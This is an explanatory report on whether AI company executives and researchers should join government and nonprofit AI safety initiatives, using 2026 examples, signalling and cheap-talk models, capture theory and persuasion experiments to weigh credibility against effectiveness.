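# Should AI industry figures join public safety initiatives? Effects on credibility and effectiveness

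## Who joins AI safety initiatives, and in what roles

Executives and researchers from AI companies take part in many AI safety initiatives. Some advise presidents, sign joint statements or fund safety research, and others have left their companies to work in government offices that test AI models. In this report, a "public safety initiative" is any government-backed or nonprofit body, programme or joint statement meant to reduce harm from AI. An "insider" is someone who works for an AI company, or did so recently enough to still have money, ties or private knowledge from it. Supporters of insider participation think these initiatives need company knowledge to do their work. Critics think that taking part improves the companies' reputations and may also win them gentler treatment.

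Other industries have debated for decades whether their own people should join public safety initiatives. The question is harder to avoid in AI because a few companies hold most of the knowledge about the most advanced ("frontier") models, while public trust in the people who run those companies is low. US officials who want to examine a model before its release generally have to ask the developer for it. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which the government asks developers for this access. According to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), the review is voluntary and lasts 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier version of the order. Officials finalised the testing framework in August but had still not released it in September, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Company leaders have meanwhile gained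 roles in international forums. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes them taking part in talks at the G7, a group of large rich democracies, and serving with heads of state on a new AI for Good Global Commission.

### Six roles

Some AI industry figures serve as advisers, who give opinions but don't make the decisions. In March 2026 Trump named the first 13 members of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin and the investor Marc Andreessen (White House, *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors*, 2026). PCAST is a general science panel, but in October a White House task force on AI asked it for a report on AI risk in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity,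 and "model control and accountability" (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026). So people who sell AI models and chips are advising on how accountable the makers of AI should be for it. The Biden administration had a similar homeland security board, whose members included the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia (Morris, *Sam Altman, Jensen Huang, and more join the federal AI safety board*, 2024).

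Signatories put their names to a promise or a warning. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is named after the administration's new official term for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described a one-page, "deliberately light-touch" pact with four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", but no law enforces it. Those involved immediately disagreed about what the signatures meant. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the pact only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks, who co-chairs PCAST, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Some people have more than one role. Zuckerberg and Huang are both on PCAST, and TechSpot's *Trump unveils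 voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* also lists them among the executives at the accord meeting.

Some companies fund safety work done by others. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry coalition that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, set up a fund of more than $10 million with philanthropic partners to support outside safety researchers. The accord's signatories have also agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Even an honest auditor has a reason to please a company they depend on for their next contract.

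Technical contributors supply methods, staff time, data or software. In 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, gathered more than 200 organisations into a consortium to support its new AI safety institute. NIST's *AISIC Member Perspectives* collects statements from members, some of whom had rather different aims. Amazon's general counsel, David Zapolsky, wrote that the company would "help inform international standards in the interest of our customers" and of the communities where it works. Elizabeth Barnes, who runs the nonprofit evaluator METR, wrote about advancing the science of evaluation.

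Hired staff work for the initiative itself. The best-known example is the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report, describes a staff of OpenAI and Google alumni, and shows four experts getting a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, once led OpenAI's governance team. She also reports directly to the Prime Minister as an adviser, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser*. Secondees do similar daily work, but they are on loan from a company that usually keeps their job open and expects them back.

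The head of a body sets its priorities, picks its staff and influences what it publishes. The AI Security Institute lists Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and entrepreneur, as its chair. Objections to insiders tend to be strongest for this role. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, called for "impartial experts" to lead the US government's working group on AI and declared that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate". In the same statement it offered to work with industry, which is consistent with wanting companies to take part but not lead.

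### Ties to a company

A person's role is what they do for the initiative, and their tie is what still connects them to a company. The two vary separately, so people in the same post can have very different private stakes.

| Tie | What the person knows | What the person could gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
| Serving executive | Strategy, budgets and release plans; often less of the technical detail | Pay, shares and a legal duty to the company |
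| Serving researcher | How current models work and fail | Pay, shares, promotion and the employer's goodwill |
| Recent leaver with equity | Methods and internal habits, though the knowledge dates quickly | Shares that rise or fall with the company |
| Recent leaver without equity | The same | Friendships, the chance of a job back, any confidentiality agreement |
| Investor | Finances and plans, sometimes of several rivals | The value of the holdings |
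| Academic with company funding | Published research, plus whatever access the company grants | The next grant, computing time, continued access |

Equity (shares, or rights to shares) matters especially because the sums are so large. Basu reported that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion and that Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to more than $2 trillion. At a $1.4 trillion valuation, a former employee who kept one hundred-thousandth of OpenAI would hold $14 million. A single decision about when models may go on sale could change the value of that stake by more than a year's pay in most government jobs.

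Researchers who sell their shares in an AI company no longer have that financial stake, but after five years there they may still see the world as its staff do and may have absorbed its view of which risks matter. Disclosure forms don't capture this well. But some people leave because they have stopped believing what their employer says about safety, so having worked at an AI company is weak evidence of whether someone favors the industry.

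### What the bodies do, and which need access

An AI safety institute is a state body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, usually without power to regulate. Britain and the United States both announced institutes in November 2023, and other countries followed. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, found that the British, American and Japanese institutes shared a focus on safety, a technical staff and a lack of regulatory powers. The institutes mainly run evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves, for instance whether it can help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. They also do research, help to write standards, and bring governments and companies together. The EU's AI Office does similar testing but, unlike the institutes, also regulates the market.

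AI safety institutes depend heavily on companies for access, because they cannot buy a model that its developer has not released. The US testing centre, founded as the US AI Safety Institute and later renamed CAISI, therefore works through agreements with developers. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for testing before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Araujo and his co-authors judged this kind of early access productive, and essential if the institutes are to examine the newest systems. They also raised the concern that officials who need a company's cooperation may treat it leniently, and that a voluntary arrangement that seems to work may weaken support for binding rules. To guard against these risks, they suggested that institutes be transparent and leave regulation to other agencies.

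The American centre has since become less transparent. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, found that CAISI (since October CAISSI) had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that officials would mute its findings in deference to the industry. Others saw a chance of more prominence and money for the centre, which gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more support, which could reflect public spirit or a preference for a friendly tester over a regulator. The British institute can also be hard to question. In September, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to its director that a meeting request made in July had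 gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

An advisory board hears evidence and writes recommendations that officials are free to ignore. It does no testing, so it can function without access to models. It relies on what its members know and choose to share, which is why governments fill such boards with executives.

Industry coalitions belong to their member companies, which share information about threats, agree on common practices and sometimes fund research. Members have the access they need because they own the models, but they also decide how much to tell the public.

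Safety nonprofits vary in how much they depend on AI developers. METR and Apollo Research evaluate models but, much like government institutes, they need a developer's permission to test unreleased ones. An evaluator that publicly attacks a developer risks losing that access. The Future of Life Institute can campaign without access to unreleased models, so it has less to lose by criticizing developers, but it also has less first-hand knowledge.

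### Credibility and effectiveness

Credibility is how far an audience believes a source, and it depends on how expert and how honest the source seems. Audiences often see industry insiders as expert but doubt their honesty. A lab's warning that its model is dangerously powerful also advertises the model. A commentator quoted in Axios's *AI+ Government* said that frontier labs were raising alarms "for good reasons" but also had "economic incentives to trumpet their capabilities".

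A person has a conflict of interest when a private stake could sway a judgement they owe to the public, even if they judge perfectly fairly. The revolving door is the movement of staff, in either direction, between an industry and the bodies that oversee it. Regulatory capture happens when a public body's decisions bend towards the industry it is meant to oversee. These ideas are distinct, though people often confuse them. An institute full of former company staff may still reach harsh findings. An institute could also be captured without hiring any insiders, if it relies on companies for every model it tests.

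Effectiveness is how much an initiative changes what companies or governments do about safety, which is different from how people regard it. Hiring from industry can make an initiative more effective but less credible. Suppose a safety institute hires ten researchers from the company whose models it tests. They know where such models tend to break and whom to call when one does, so the institute finds more faults and gets more of them fixed. But when a newspaper reports where the researchers used to work, readers start to doubt the institute's findings that models are safe, even when those findings are accurate.

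An initiative can also look credible without being effective. An institute that bars anyone with company ties may look independent but run shallow tests. A famous executive may make an advisory board look serious to people who respect expertise, but change nothing that any company does. Much of the benefit may then go to the executive's company, which can cite the seat as proof of good faith.

A safety body without regulatory power eventually needs credibility to be effective, because it has to persuade others to act. Ministers must believe its findings before they act on them, and companies must take its criticism seriously enough to delay a launch. An institute that gives up credibility for better access may find that nobody acts on what it learns. Credibility also depends on the audience. Company engineers may trust a tester because she used to work beside them, and voters may distrust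 her for the same reason.

### Kinds of evidence

Nobody has compared two otherwise identical safety institutes, one with industry insiders and one without, so the available evidence is less direct.

Economists can work out when joining an initiative is a costly signal, meaning an act that shows commitment because someone uncommitted would have to give up too much to copy it. Their conclusions hold only if the model's assumptions about what people give up by joining are realistic. Experimenters can tell one group about a speaker's financial stake, withhold it from another, and compare how much each group believes the speaker. This isolates the effect of disclosure, but it measures credibility among strangers over a few minutes and reveals little about whether a safety institute does its job. Opinion surveys have the same limit, because people can distrust an executive whose advice is good.

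Interviews and documents give more direct evidence of effectiveness because they can show how a company tried to change a policy. But they seldom show what the policy would have been otherwise, and the people involved choose what to tell. Researchers who want measurable outcomes have to study older industries such as medicines and finance, which have enough votes, approvals and job moves to count. Those findings are hard to apply to AI because most AI safety institutes, unlike medicines regulators, cannot keep a product off the market. Case histories from tobacco or aviation follow a relationship over decades, but they cover scandals and triumphs more often than dull arrangements that worked tolerably well. The AI cases are the most relevant but provide the least evidence. There are only a handful of bodies, none more than a few years old, and several changed their name, leader or mission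 before anyone could measure what they achieved.

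## Theory: what each side gains, and when joining is a credible signal

When an AI company sends people to a safety initiative, the company, the people it sends, the initiative and the government behind it each usually expect to gain something. Economists and political scientists have theories about when the public can learn anything from such an arrangement, when an insider's advice is worth having and how the relationship can go wrong. Most of these theories are older than the AI industry and all of them simplify, but they help show which facts about an insider matter.

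### What each party gains and risks

A company's most obvious gain is reputation, and a seat on a presidential council provides some of it for very little effort. Early notice may be more valuable. A company whose staff help to draft a testing standard learns what the tests will measure months before its rivals can read the published version. The same staff can also argue for tests that their own models pass comfortably. But the company has to disclose things it would rather keep private. Testers may find a dangerous flaw just before a launch, methods may leak to competitors through a shared working group, and an institute's written warning could later be used in a lawsuit. Promises also constrain a company a little, even when no law enforces them, because breaking one in public is embarrassing.

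What individuals gain and give up by joining depends a lot on whether they have to leave their company. A serving executive who joins an advisory board keeps their salary and shares, gains standing and a chance to be heard by ministers, and gives up a few days a year. A researcher who resigns to work in a government institute gains influence over how the state tests AI, but takes a pay cut, may have to give up shares, and may find that former colleagues speak less freely around them. So the people who keep the strongest ties to a company give up the least by joining.

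Safety initiatives gain skill and access to models. The American institute had only about a dozen staff in 2024, according to Araujo and colleagues, and a team that small cannot work out for itself how each developer trains and tests its systems. But the initiatives also risk their independence, because a tester who needs access to a company's next model has a reason to soften the report on its current one.

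Governments get expertise they would struggle to hire at civil service salaries, and they also get political cover. If an AI system causes a disaster, a minister who consulted the industry's best-known scientists is easier to defend than one who consulted nobody. A minister who would rather not legislate can point to a voluntary pledge. This cover works even if the advice was poor or ignored, so a government's eagerness to recruit famous executives is weak evidence that those executives are useful.

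### When joining is a credible signal

Careless companies also like a good reputation, so joining an initiative doesn't prove that a company cares about safety. The economist Michael Spence studied a similar problem in the job market, and *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) uses his work as the standard example of signaling. Employers can see a worker's degree but not their ability. If able workers find degrees easier to get, they will study for longer than less able workers think worthwhile, and employers can sensibly pay graduates more, even if the degree teaches nothing useful.

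An action is generally a credible signal of an AI company's commitment to safety only if it burdens uncommitted companies more than committed ones. A committed company here means one that would accept lower profits to avoid serious harm. A burden that falls equally on all companies will often fail to separate the two groups.

A worked example shows how much this matters. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 0.30 chance that a company is committed, and expects a committed company to join a safety initiative with probability 0.95. Suppose also that joining is cheap, so that an uncommitted company joins with probability 0.80. Out of 1,000 such companies, 300 are committed and 285 of those join. Of the 700 uncommitted companies, 560 join. The observer who sees a company join should therefore believe that it is committed with probability

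285 / (285 + 560) ≈ 0.34.

The news of its joining has moved the observer by four percentage points. Now suppose joining is costly in a way that puts off uncommitted companies, so that they join with probability 0.20. Then only 140 of them join, and the observer's belief should rise to

285 / (285 + 140) ≈ 0.67.

The committed companies behaved identically in both cases. What changed was how many of the others copied them.

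Refusing to join an initiative that demands little is much more informative than joining it. In that case, 15 committed companies and 140 uncommitted ones stay out, so the estimated probability that a company is committed falls from 0.30 to about 0.10 if it refuses. This gives companies a reason to join whatever they think of the initiative, which makes joining even less informative.

In the extreme case, this produces a pooling equilibrium, in which every type of sender sends the same signal and the audience learns nothing. The White House accord, which six companies signed together and no law enforces, looks close to that. The Frontier Model Forum's research fund isn't much better as a signal, because a company with no interest in safety could also afford it. If OpenAI had paid for all of it alone, it would have spent less than a thousandth of one percent of the valuation it was seeking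 in 2026. Even so, the fund may well pay for good research.

A more informative commitment would hurt companies that have neglected safety much more than those that haven't. Suppose a company agrees to let outside testers publish their findings unedited and to hold back any model that fails. A company that has worked hard on safety expects few bad findings and gives up little, while one that has cut corners expects to lose months of sales. Among individuals, a researcher who gives up valuable shares to join a safety institute sends a stronger signal than an executive who joins a board and keeps their shares.

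This theory has two problems when applied to AI companies. First, nobody knows the 0.20 or the 0.80, so observers have to guess how likely an uncommitted company is to act the same way. Someone who already distrusts the industry will guess a high probability and learn little from anything a company does. Second, the theory treats commitment as a fixed trait, but a company can change its chief executive, take money from new investors or fall behind a rival, so a sacrifice in 2023 is only modest evidence of its commitment in 2026.

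An observer can also misread why someone makes a sacrifice. A large developer may accept an expensive testing regime because smaller rivals can't afford it, a reason that has nothing to do with safety. Sacrifices can be wasteful, too. Sobel shows that in the standard model, every sender except the lowest type ends up worse off than if the audience could see the truth. An institute that demanded ruinous sacrifices from its recruits would get sincere people but lose good candidates who couldn't afford to join. It would do better to ask for sacrifices that are useful in themselves, such as paying for an audit or opening a model to inspection.

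### How much an interested adviser can convey

An insider who joins and advises an official may know more than the official but want a somewhat different decision. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much the official can learn in this situation, and economists still start from their model when studying biased advice.

Applied to AI, the model has an adviser who knows how safe a new system is and an official who doesn't. Safety is a number θ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The adviser sends a message, and the official then chooses a, the degree of freedom the developer will have to sell the system. The official wants a to match θ and suffers a loss of (a − θ)². The adviser wants a to be slightly higher and suffers a loss of (a − θ − b)², where b is the adviser's bias. Sending a message doesn't itself add to the adviser's loss,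 and the official can't check whether the message is true.

Even a small bias keeps the adviser from reporting θ exactly. Say b is 0.1 and the official believes any number the adviser gives. An adviser who knows that θ is 0.5 will then report 0.6. If the official learns to subtract 0.1 from every report, the adviser has a reason to add 0.2. Precise reporting is never stable, because the adviser always wants to push the number higher than the official expects. Rough categories can still work, because claiming the next category up would raise the official's estimate further than even the adviser wants.

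Take two categories, "risky" for values of θ below some cutoff x and "fairly safe" for values above it. An official who hears "risky" does best to choose the middle of the lower range, x/2. On hearing "fairly safe", the official chooses the middle of the upper range, (1 + x)/2. For the categories to hold, an adviser who sees exactly x must be indifferent between them. That adviser's ideal decision is x + b, so x + b must lie halfway between the official's two responses:

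x + b = (1 + 2x)/4, which gives x = 1/2 − 2b.

With b = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3. The official chooses 0.15 after hearing "risky" and 0.65 after hearing "fairly safe". An adviser at the cutoff prefers 0.40, which is equally far from both.

The same reasoning works for any number of categories. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, derives the condition at each cutoff, which makes every category 4b wider than the one below it. If there are N categories and their widths add up to 1, the lowest has a width of 1/N − 2(N − 1)b. That has to be more than zero, so

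2N(N − 1)b < 1.

*Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017) derives the same limit slightly differently. With b = 0.1, two categories are possible because 2 × 2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.4, which is below 1, but three are not because 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.1 = 1.2. Once b reaches 0.25, even two categories are impossible, since 2 × 2 × 1 × 0.25 = 1 and the cutoff between them is zero. The adviser then says the same thing whatever the truth is, so the official learns nothing.

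The table shows the official's average loss for several levels of bias, assuming the most informative set of categories. An official with no adviser would choose 0.5 every time and lose 0.083 on average.

| Adviser's bias (b) | Distinguishable messages | Official's average loss after advice | Official's average loss if the adviser decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
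| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.25 | 1 (nothing conveyed) | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| 0.35 | 1 (nothing conveyed) | 0.083 | 0.123 |

A mildly biased adviser is much better than none. At b = 0.1, the adviser can send the official only one of two messages, yet the official still avoids 63% of the loss from ignorance. Selling enough shares to cut b from 0.10 to 0.05 would halve the remaining loss, which is a decent argument for divestment rules that let experts stay.

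The categories also differ in width. At b = 0.1, "risky" narrows θ to a range 0.3 wide, and "fairly safe" to a range 0.7 wide. Officials therefore learn more from an insider's warning than from a reassurance, provided the insider really wants looser treatment. The reverse would be true for a company that uses alarm as advertising.

The last column shows the official's loss from letting the adviser decide. The adviser picks θ + b, so the official loses b². At a bias of 0.1, that is about a third of the loss after advice, because the adviser uses everything they know instead of reducing it to one of two words. Critics of insiders have to answer this result, since someone could take it as an argument for letting insiders run safety institutes. But the argument depends on the bias being small. Above about 0.29, the official would do better to decide without the adviser, and outsiders have no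 good way to measure the bias of a person with millions of dollars in shares.

### Evidence that an official can check

The main objection to applying this model to AI is that insiders can back up what they say by handing over test results, internal records or the AI model itself. The conclusions change a lot once officials can verify information. As Sobel describes it, the sender with the best news has every reason to prove it, so silence suggests worse news. The sender with the second-best news then wants to prove that too, and so on until everyone has revealed what they know.

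This unravelling requires that officials know what evidence exists and that senders can prove the things that matter. In Sobel's example, a pianist can prove that she is at least as good as her performance, but not that she is no better, since she may have played badly on purpose. Safety testing has the same problem. A developer can show that its model is able to design a cyberattack by having it do so, but it can't show in the same way that the model is unable to, which is usually what it wants to prove before a launch. Outside testers with deep access can reduce this problem by trying hard to draw the ability out. An initiative should therefore generally prefer an insider who brings records and access over one who brings only opinions, however distinguished.

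Real people may also be more honest than the model assumes. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2009) found that senders in laboratory experiments conveyed less when their interests differed from the receiver's, as Crawford and Sobel predicted, but still revealed more than the theory allows. Average payoffs were nevertheless close to the predictions. The extra honesty is encouraging, but the few dollars at stake in a laboratory may not tempt people as much as a fortune in shares would.

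How the two sides communicate also matters. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) found in *Noisy talk* that a little random error in communication can leave both sides better off. They trace the idea to Roger Myerson's example of a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. If the pigeon doesn't arrive, the receiver can't tell whether it got lost or was never sent, so a sender may be willing to send news they would withhold over a reliable line. An anonymous survey of a lab's staff might work similarly, since no single answer would produce a strong reaction from officials, although nobody has shown this for AI.

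Officials may also be unsure how biased an adviser is. Blume and colleagues describe work by John Morgan and Phillip Stocken in which an adviser who fully shares the receiver's goals can reveal low values exactly but not high ones. Applied to AI, this means a public-spirited insider could convey a precise warning but not a precise reassurance, because the reassurance would sound too much like what a biased colleague would say.

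### Consulting two experts

*A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) examines whether a decision maker who has heard from one informed expert gains by consulting a second. The second expert always helps if the two are biased in opposite directions, but never if they are biased in the same direction. One round of consultation doesn't bring out the whole truth, but a longer debate in which the experts can rebut each other may.

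This is a serious criticism of advisory boards made up mostly of executives, because four company leaders who all want light regulation may tell an official little more than one of them would. But their interests diverge on some questions. A developer that sells access to its models and one that gives them away would probably disagree about a rule on downloadable models, and an official could learn a good deal from hearing them argue. A board's balance therefore depends on the question, and one that looks balanced on open models may be entirely one-sided on liability.

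The result assumes that both experts know the truth, but in AI the companies' opponents often don't. A campaigner who has never seen an unreleased model can dispute a company's values and logic but not its test results. In Wolitzky's illustration of some of the most optimistic results about multiple experts, the official treats any disagreement as proof of lying and responds with a decision that both experts hate. That makes sense only if honest experts never disagree, but real experts run different tests and get different answers. Lu (2017), in *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games*, looked for outcomes that would survive small errors in what the experts observe. The official never learned the full truth in these outcomes, but it was still a good idea to consult experts whose biases were small and opposite.

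For an AI initiative, that suggests pairing a company researcher with a sceptic who has seen the same evidence, such as an evaluator with access to the model or a former employee who left over safety concerns. A critic without access would be a much weaker check on the researcher, though still useful on questions that don't depend on private data.

### Capture by interest

Theories of regulatory capture drop the assumption, made so far, that officials want the right answer. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which *Corporations and Regulators* (2013) lists among the works on capture's harmful effects, treated regulation as something an industry obtains from politicians in exchange for votes and money. The industry wants it because a state can do things a firm can't do for itself, such as hand out subsidies, keep new competitors out, hold back substitutes and prop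 up prices. On this view, a company that asks for regulation may simply be seeking these benefits.

The mechanism depends on who has enough at stake to get involved. If a rule moves $1 billion from 300 million consumers to five firms, each consumer loses a little over $3 and probably never hears about it, while each firm gains $200 million and can afford many lobbyists. Stigler tested the idea on American states' truck weight limits in the early 1930s and found looser limits where farmers, who had political influence, owned more trucks.

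In AI, the most obvious gain for established developers would be a licensing or testing regime that they can afford and newcomers can't. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) describes leading AI firms as rent-seeking, meaning that they use political influence to gain at everyone else's expense. The paper is more an argument than a measurement, and it would take interview and document studies to establish how far companies have changed AI policy.

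Stigler's theory explains too much if people apply it to every rule that a company likes, because a testing requirement could protect the public and burden small rivals at the same time. The theory also does not easily explain cases in which an industry loses, and Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, points out that general interests sometimes beat special ones. It is also harder to apply to AI safety institutes, because most have no regulatory powers and so can offer little of what Stigler thought industries wanted. They can still provide things that are useful to a developer, such as a favourable test result or a reason for lawmakers to put off binding rules.

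### Cultural capture

James Kwak, a law professor, tried to explain why American financial regulators were so accommodating to banks before the 2008 crisis. He thought the familiar material explanations were incomplete. These were that agencies may depend on the firms they oversee for funds, that legislators who take the industry's money may pressure agencies, and that officials may hope for a better-paid job later. But many regulators seem to have sincerely believed that deregulation was good for the public, and it was harder to explain how they came to believe it.

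Kwak proposed that people absorb beliefs from those around them, for reasons that have little to do with argument or evidence. According to ProMarket's summary of Kwak's account, regulators are more likely to adopt a position when it comes from someone they see as part of their own group, someone of higher social or intellectual status, or someone they know socially. Kwak also cites the economist Willem Buiter, who described Federal Reserve officials absorbing the financial sector's view of reality "as if by osmosis".

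This could plausibly happen in AI safety, even to people who never worked at a lab. An institute's staff may have studied with the people whose models they test, and may go to the same parties. A famous scientist at a lab has more prestige than nearly anyone in government. Divestment and recusal don't remove these influences.

Insiders' influence might affect the choice of topics before it affects any findings. Hazra and colleagues argue that AI safety work concentrates on harmful content, manipulation and catastrophic risks while neglecting AI's effects on workers, and they recommend involving a broader range of people to avoid capture. They don't show that insiders caused this emphasis. Many researchers with no company ties also worry about catastrophic risks, perhaps because the risks are real.

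Cultural capture is hard to identify because a regulator who agrees with a company may have fallen under its influence or may have heard a good argument. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, acknowledges this, writing that "Regulatory decisions are always overdetermined" and that it is hard to find data on things like which regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children. Even the financial crisis doesn't settle whether regulators were captured, since a reasonable policy can have a terrible result through bad luck. Wallach, in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, calls capture in general a "rather undisciplined political idea".

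In 2003 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervised America's national banks, proposed two rules that would let those banks escape more state laws. It received over 2,700 comment letters. Kwak reports that, leaving aside form letters, most opposed the rules, and the only category of respondent without a majority against consisted of parts of the banking industry. The agency made some changes but wouldn't change its position on the central issue. A sincere official could have reached that decision on the merits. But when an agency hears objections from nearly everyone except the industry and sides with the industry anyway, it at least owes the public a detailed explanation. The same test would be fair for an AI institute, if it published enough for anyone to apply it.

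### Whether a body without insiders is ignorant

Supporters of insider participation often argue that a safety body without insiders would lack the knowledge to do its job. Crawford and Sobel's model gives them some support. In it, a moderately biased adviser greatly reduces the official's losses, and even a hopelessly biased one does no harm. But the hopelessly biased adviser is harmless only because the official knows the adviser's bias and discounts for it perfectly. Kwak's regulators don't discount, because they think of the adviser as a friend or a superior mind, so biased advice can be worse for them than no advice. The value of insider participation therefore depends a good deal on whether the officials who listen to insiders can judge what they hear.

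That depends partly on who else the body employs. Kwak quotes the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley, who warned that an agency acting in good faith may rely on companies for information and "lack the means or ability to review that information skeptically". Another legal scholar, Wendy Wagner, has described how companies can overwhelm an agency with complex material it must consider. An institute that refused to hire anyone with industry experience could have both problems, and its staff might not notice when a company had run the wrong test. A few former lab engineers could spot the problem quickly. They could also bring the lab's assumptions with them, so hiring them reduces one kind of capture and may increase the other.

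*Advice and Competence* (2025), a theoretical paper on bureaucrats and the leaders they serve, finds that there can be a trade-off between an adviser's competence and the quality of the advice in a wide range of circumstances. A minister who appoints the most knowledgeable person available may therefore not get the most useful advice.

The argument that institutes need insiders' knowledge is also stronger for some roles than for others. An institute can learn what an executive knows by calling the executive as a witness, without giving them a vote or control over the budget. It can hire researchers who have left a company and sold their shares. If it had the legal power to demand documents, it could get much of the rest without relying on companies' goodwill. Excluding insiders altogether would therefore do the most harm to institutes without that power, which are also the most exposed to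 company influence. Supporters have a good case that these institutes need people who know how the labs work, but a much weaker one that such people must keep their shares or be in charge.

### Exit and voice

An individual researcher who thinks an employer is being reckless can leave, or stay and try to change the organisation from within. The economist Albert Hirschman gave these options their usual names, exit and voice, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work.

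Hirschman saw that a credible threat of exit strengthens voice, because managers take complaints more seriously from people who might leave. But he also saw that the people who care most about quality are often the first to go, which leaves the organisation without its best critics. If the ten most safety-minded researchers at a lab all moved to a government institute, the institute would improve and the lab might get worse. Whether the public gained would depend on whether the institute could influence the lab from outside, and an institute without regulatory power might not be able to.

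Members of a safety initiative's advisory board face the same choice if they think companies are using the initiative for publicity. They can resign publicly or stay and try to improve its report. Hirschman was wary of people who always choose to stay. Drawing on accounts of American officials who doubted the Vietnam War, he described how a government can tame its dissenters by giving them a recognised role. Everyone expects the official doubter to object, so colleagues listen politely, feel they have heard both sides and carry on as before. The doubter feels useful and doesn't resign. A company's safety team, or the only critic on a board of executives, could end up in the same position.

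The usual objection to Hirschman's scheme is that people can use exit and voice together instead of choosing between them. Someone who leaves an AI company can be a louder critic from outside, and perhaps an effective one, as long as no confidentiality agreement prevents it. Hirschman came to accept something like this after the collapse of East Germany in 1989, when mass emigration and mass protest reinforced each other.

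Outsiders also find it very hard to tell why somebody has stayed. One researcher may stay at a lab because they are quietly winning arguments about safety, and another because their shares will be worth more next year. Both will say that they are having an influence, and if the arguments are private, outsiders can't check. In the signalling model, both types stay, so staying doesn't distinguish them. A resignation that costs a person a great deal of money is better evidence of their sincerity, but it doesn't show that they were right about the risk or that leaving did any good.

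## Experiments on how audiences judge a speaker with a stake

People who hear an AI executive talk about safety usually can't see the executive's shares, contracts or private doubts, so they have to guess how much the speaker's stake has shaped the message. Psychologists have studied guesses like these for decades. Few of their experiments involve AI, and most participants had little to lose from a wrong answer. But the experiments do test the assumption behind Crawford and Sobel's model of biased advice that listeners who know about a bias will correct for it properly.

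### Speaking against one's own interest

In a well-known experiment that Walster, Aronson and Abrahams published in 1966, a criminal who argued for stronger law enforcement was very persuasive (Rozenberg Quarterly, *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion*). Criminals don't usually gain from stronger law enforcement, so listeners couldn't attribute the argument to self-interest. People often reason the same way about AI, and think that if a chief executive says their own product could be dangerous, it is probably true.

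Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) separated two reasons for doubting a speaker. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes their method. Participants read about a small town in the American West whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could change its waste disposal drastically and risk financial trouble, or change it gradually and risk ruining the river for good. They then read a pro-environment campaign speech by a lawyer running for mayor. Some learned that the lawyer had earlier ties to industry or to environmental interests. Some learned whether the audience for the speech was company workers or a mixture of environmentalists and people who depended on tourism.

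When the lawyer had environmental ties, participants thought the speech was sincere but suspected that the lawyer had a slanted view of the facts, which Eagly and her co-authors called a knowledge bias. When the lawyer was speaking to environmentalists, participants suspected a reporting bias, meaning that the lawyer might know better but was telling the crowd what it wanted to hear. Either suspicion made the speech less persuasive. The speech was more persuasive when the lawyer's background or audience gave the lawyer a reason to argue the opposite, because participants then tended to conclude that the facts had led the lawyer to the position.

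Audiences can suspect AI insiders of both biases. A researcher who has absorbed a lab's outlook may have a knowledge bias, which selling shares won't remove. An executive who privately doubts the lab's testing but hopes to sell shares next month has a motive to hide those doubts, which would be a reporting bias.

Later research suggests that speaking against one's own interest is less persuasive than the story of the criminal implies. Herne, Sipinen and colleagues (2022), in *The Force of the Argument Source*, reviewed the literature and found solid evidence that people who argue for their own interests persuade less well than neutral speakers or "reluctant" ones, who argue against their own interests. But they found no reliable difference between reluctant and neutral speakers.

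They then ran their own experiment with 1,600 Finnish adults and 225 students, who rated the quality of short arguments on subjects such as wind power, wolf numbers and refugee policy. Some participants read that the argument came from a self-interested speaker, who would benefit from the proposal, some that it came from a reluctant speaker, who would lose by it, and some that it came from a neutral speaker, who had no stake. Some of the adults saw no speaker. Overall, participants rated arguments from neutral speakers higher than those from reluctant speakers, but not higher than those from self-interested ones. They also rated reluctant speakers low on credibility.

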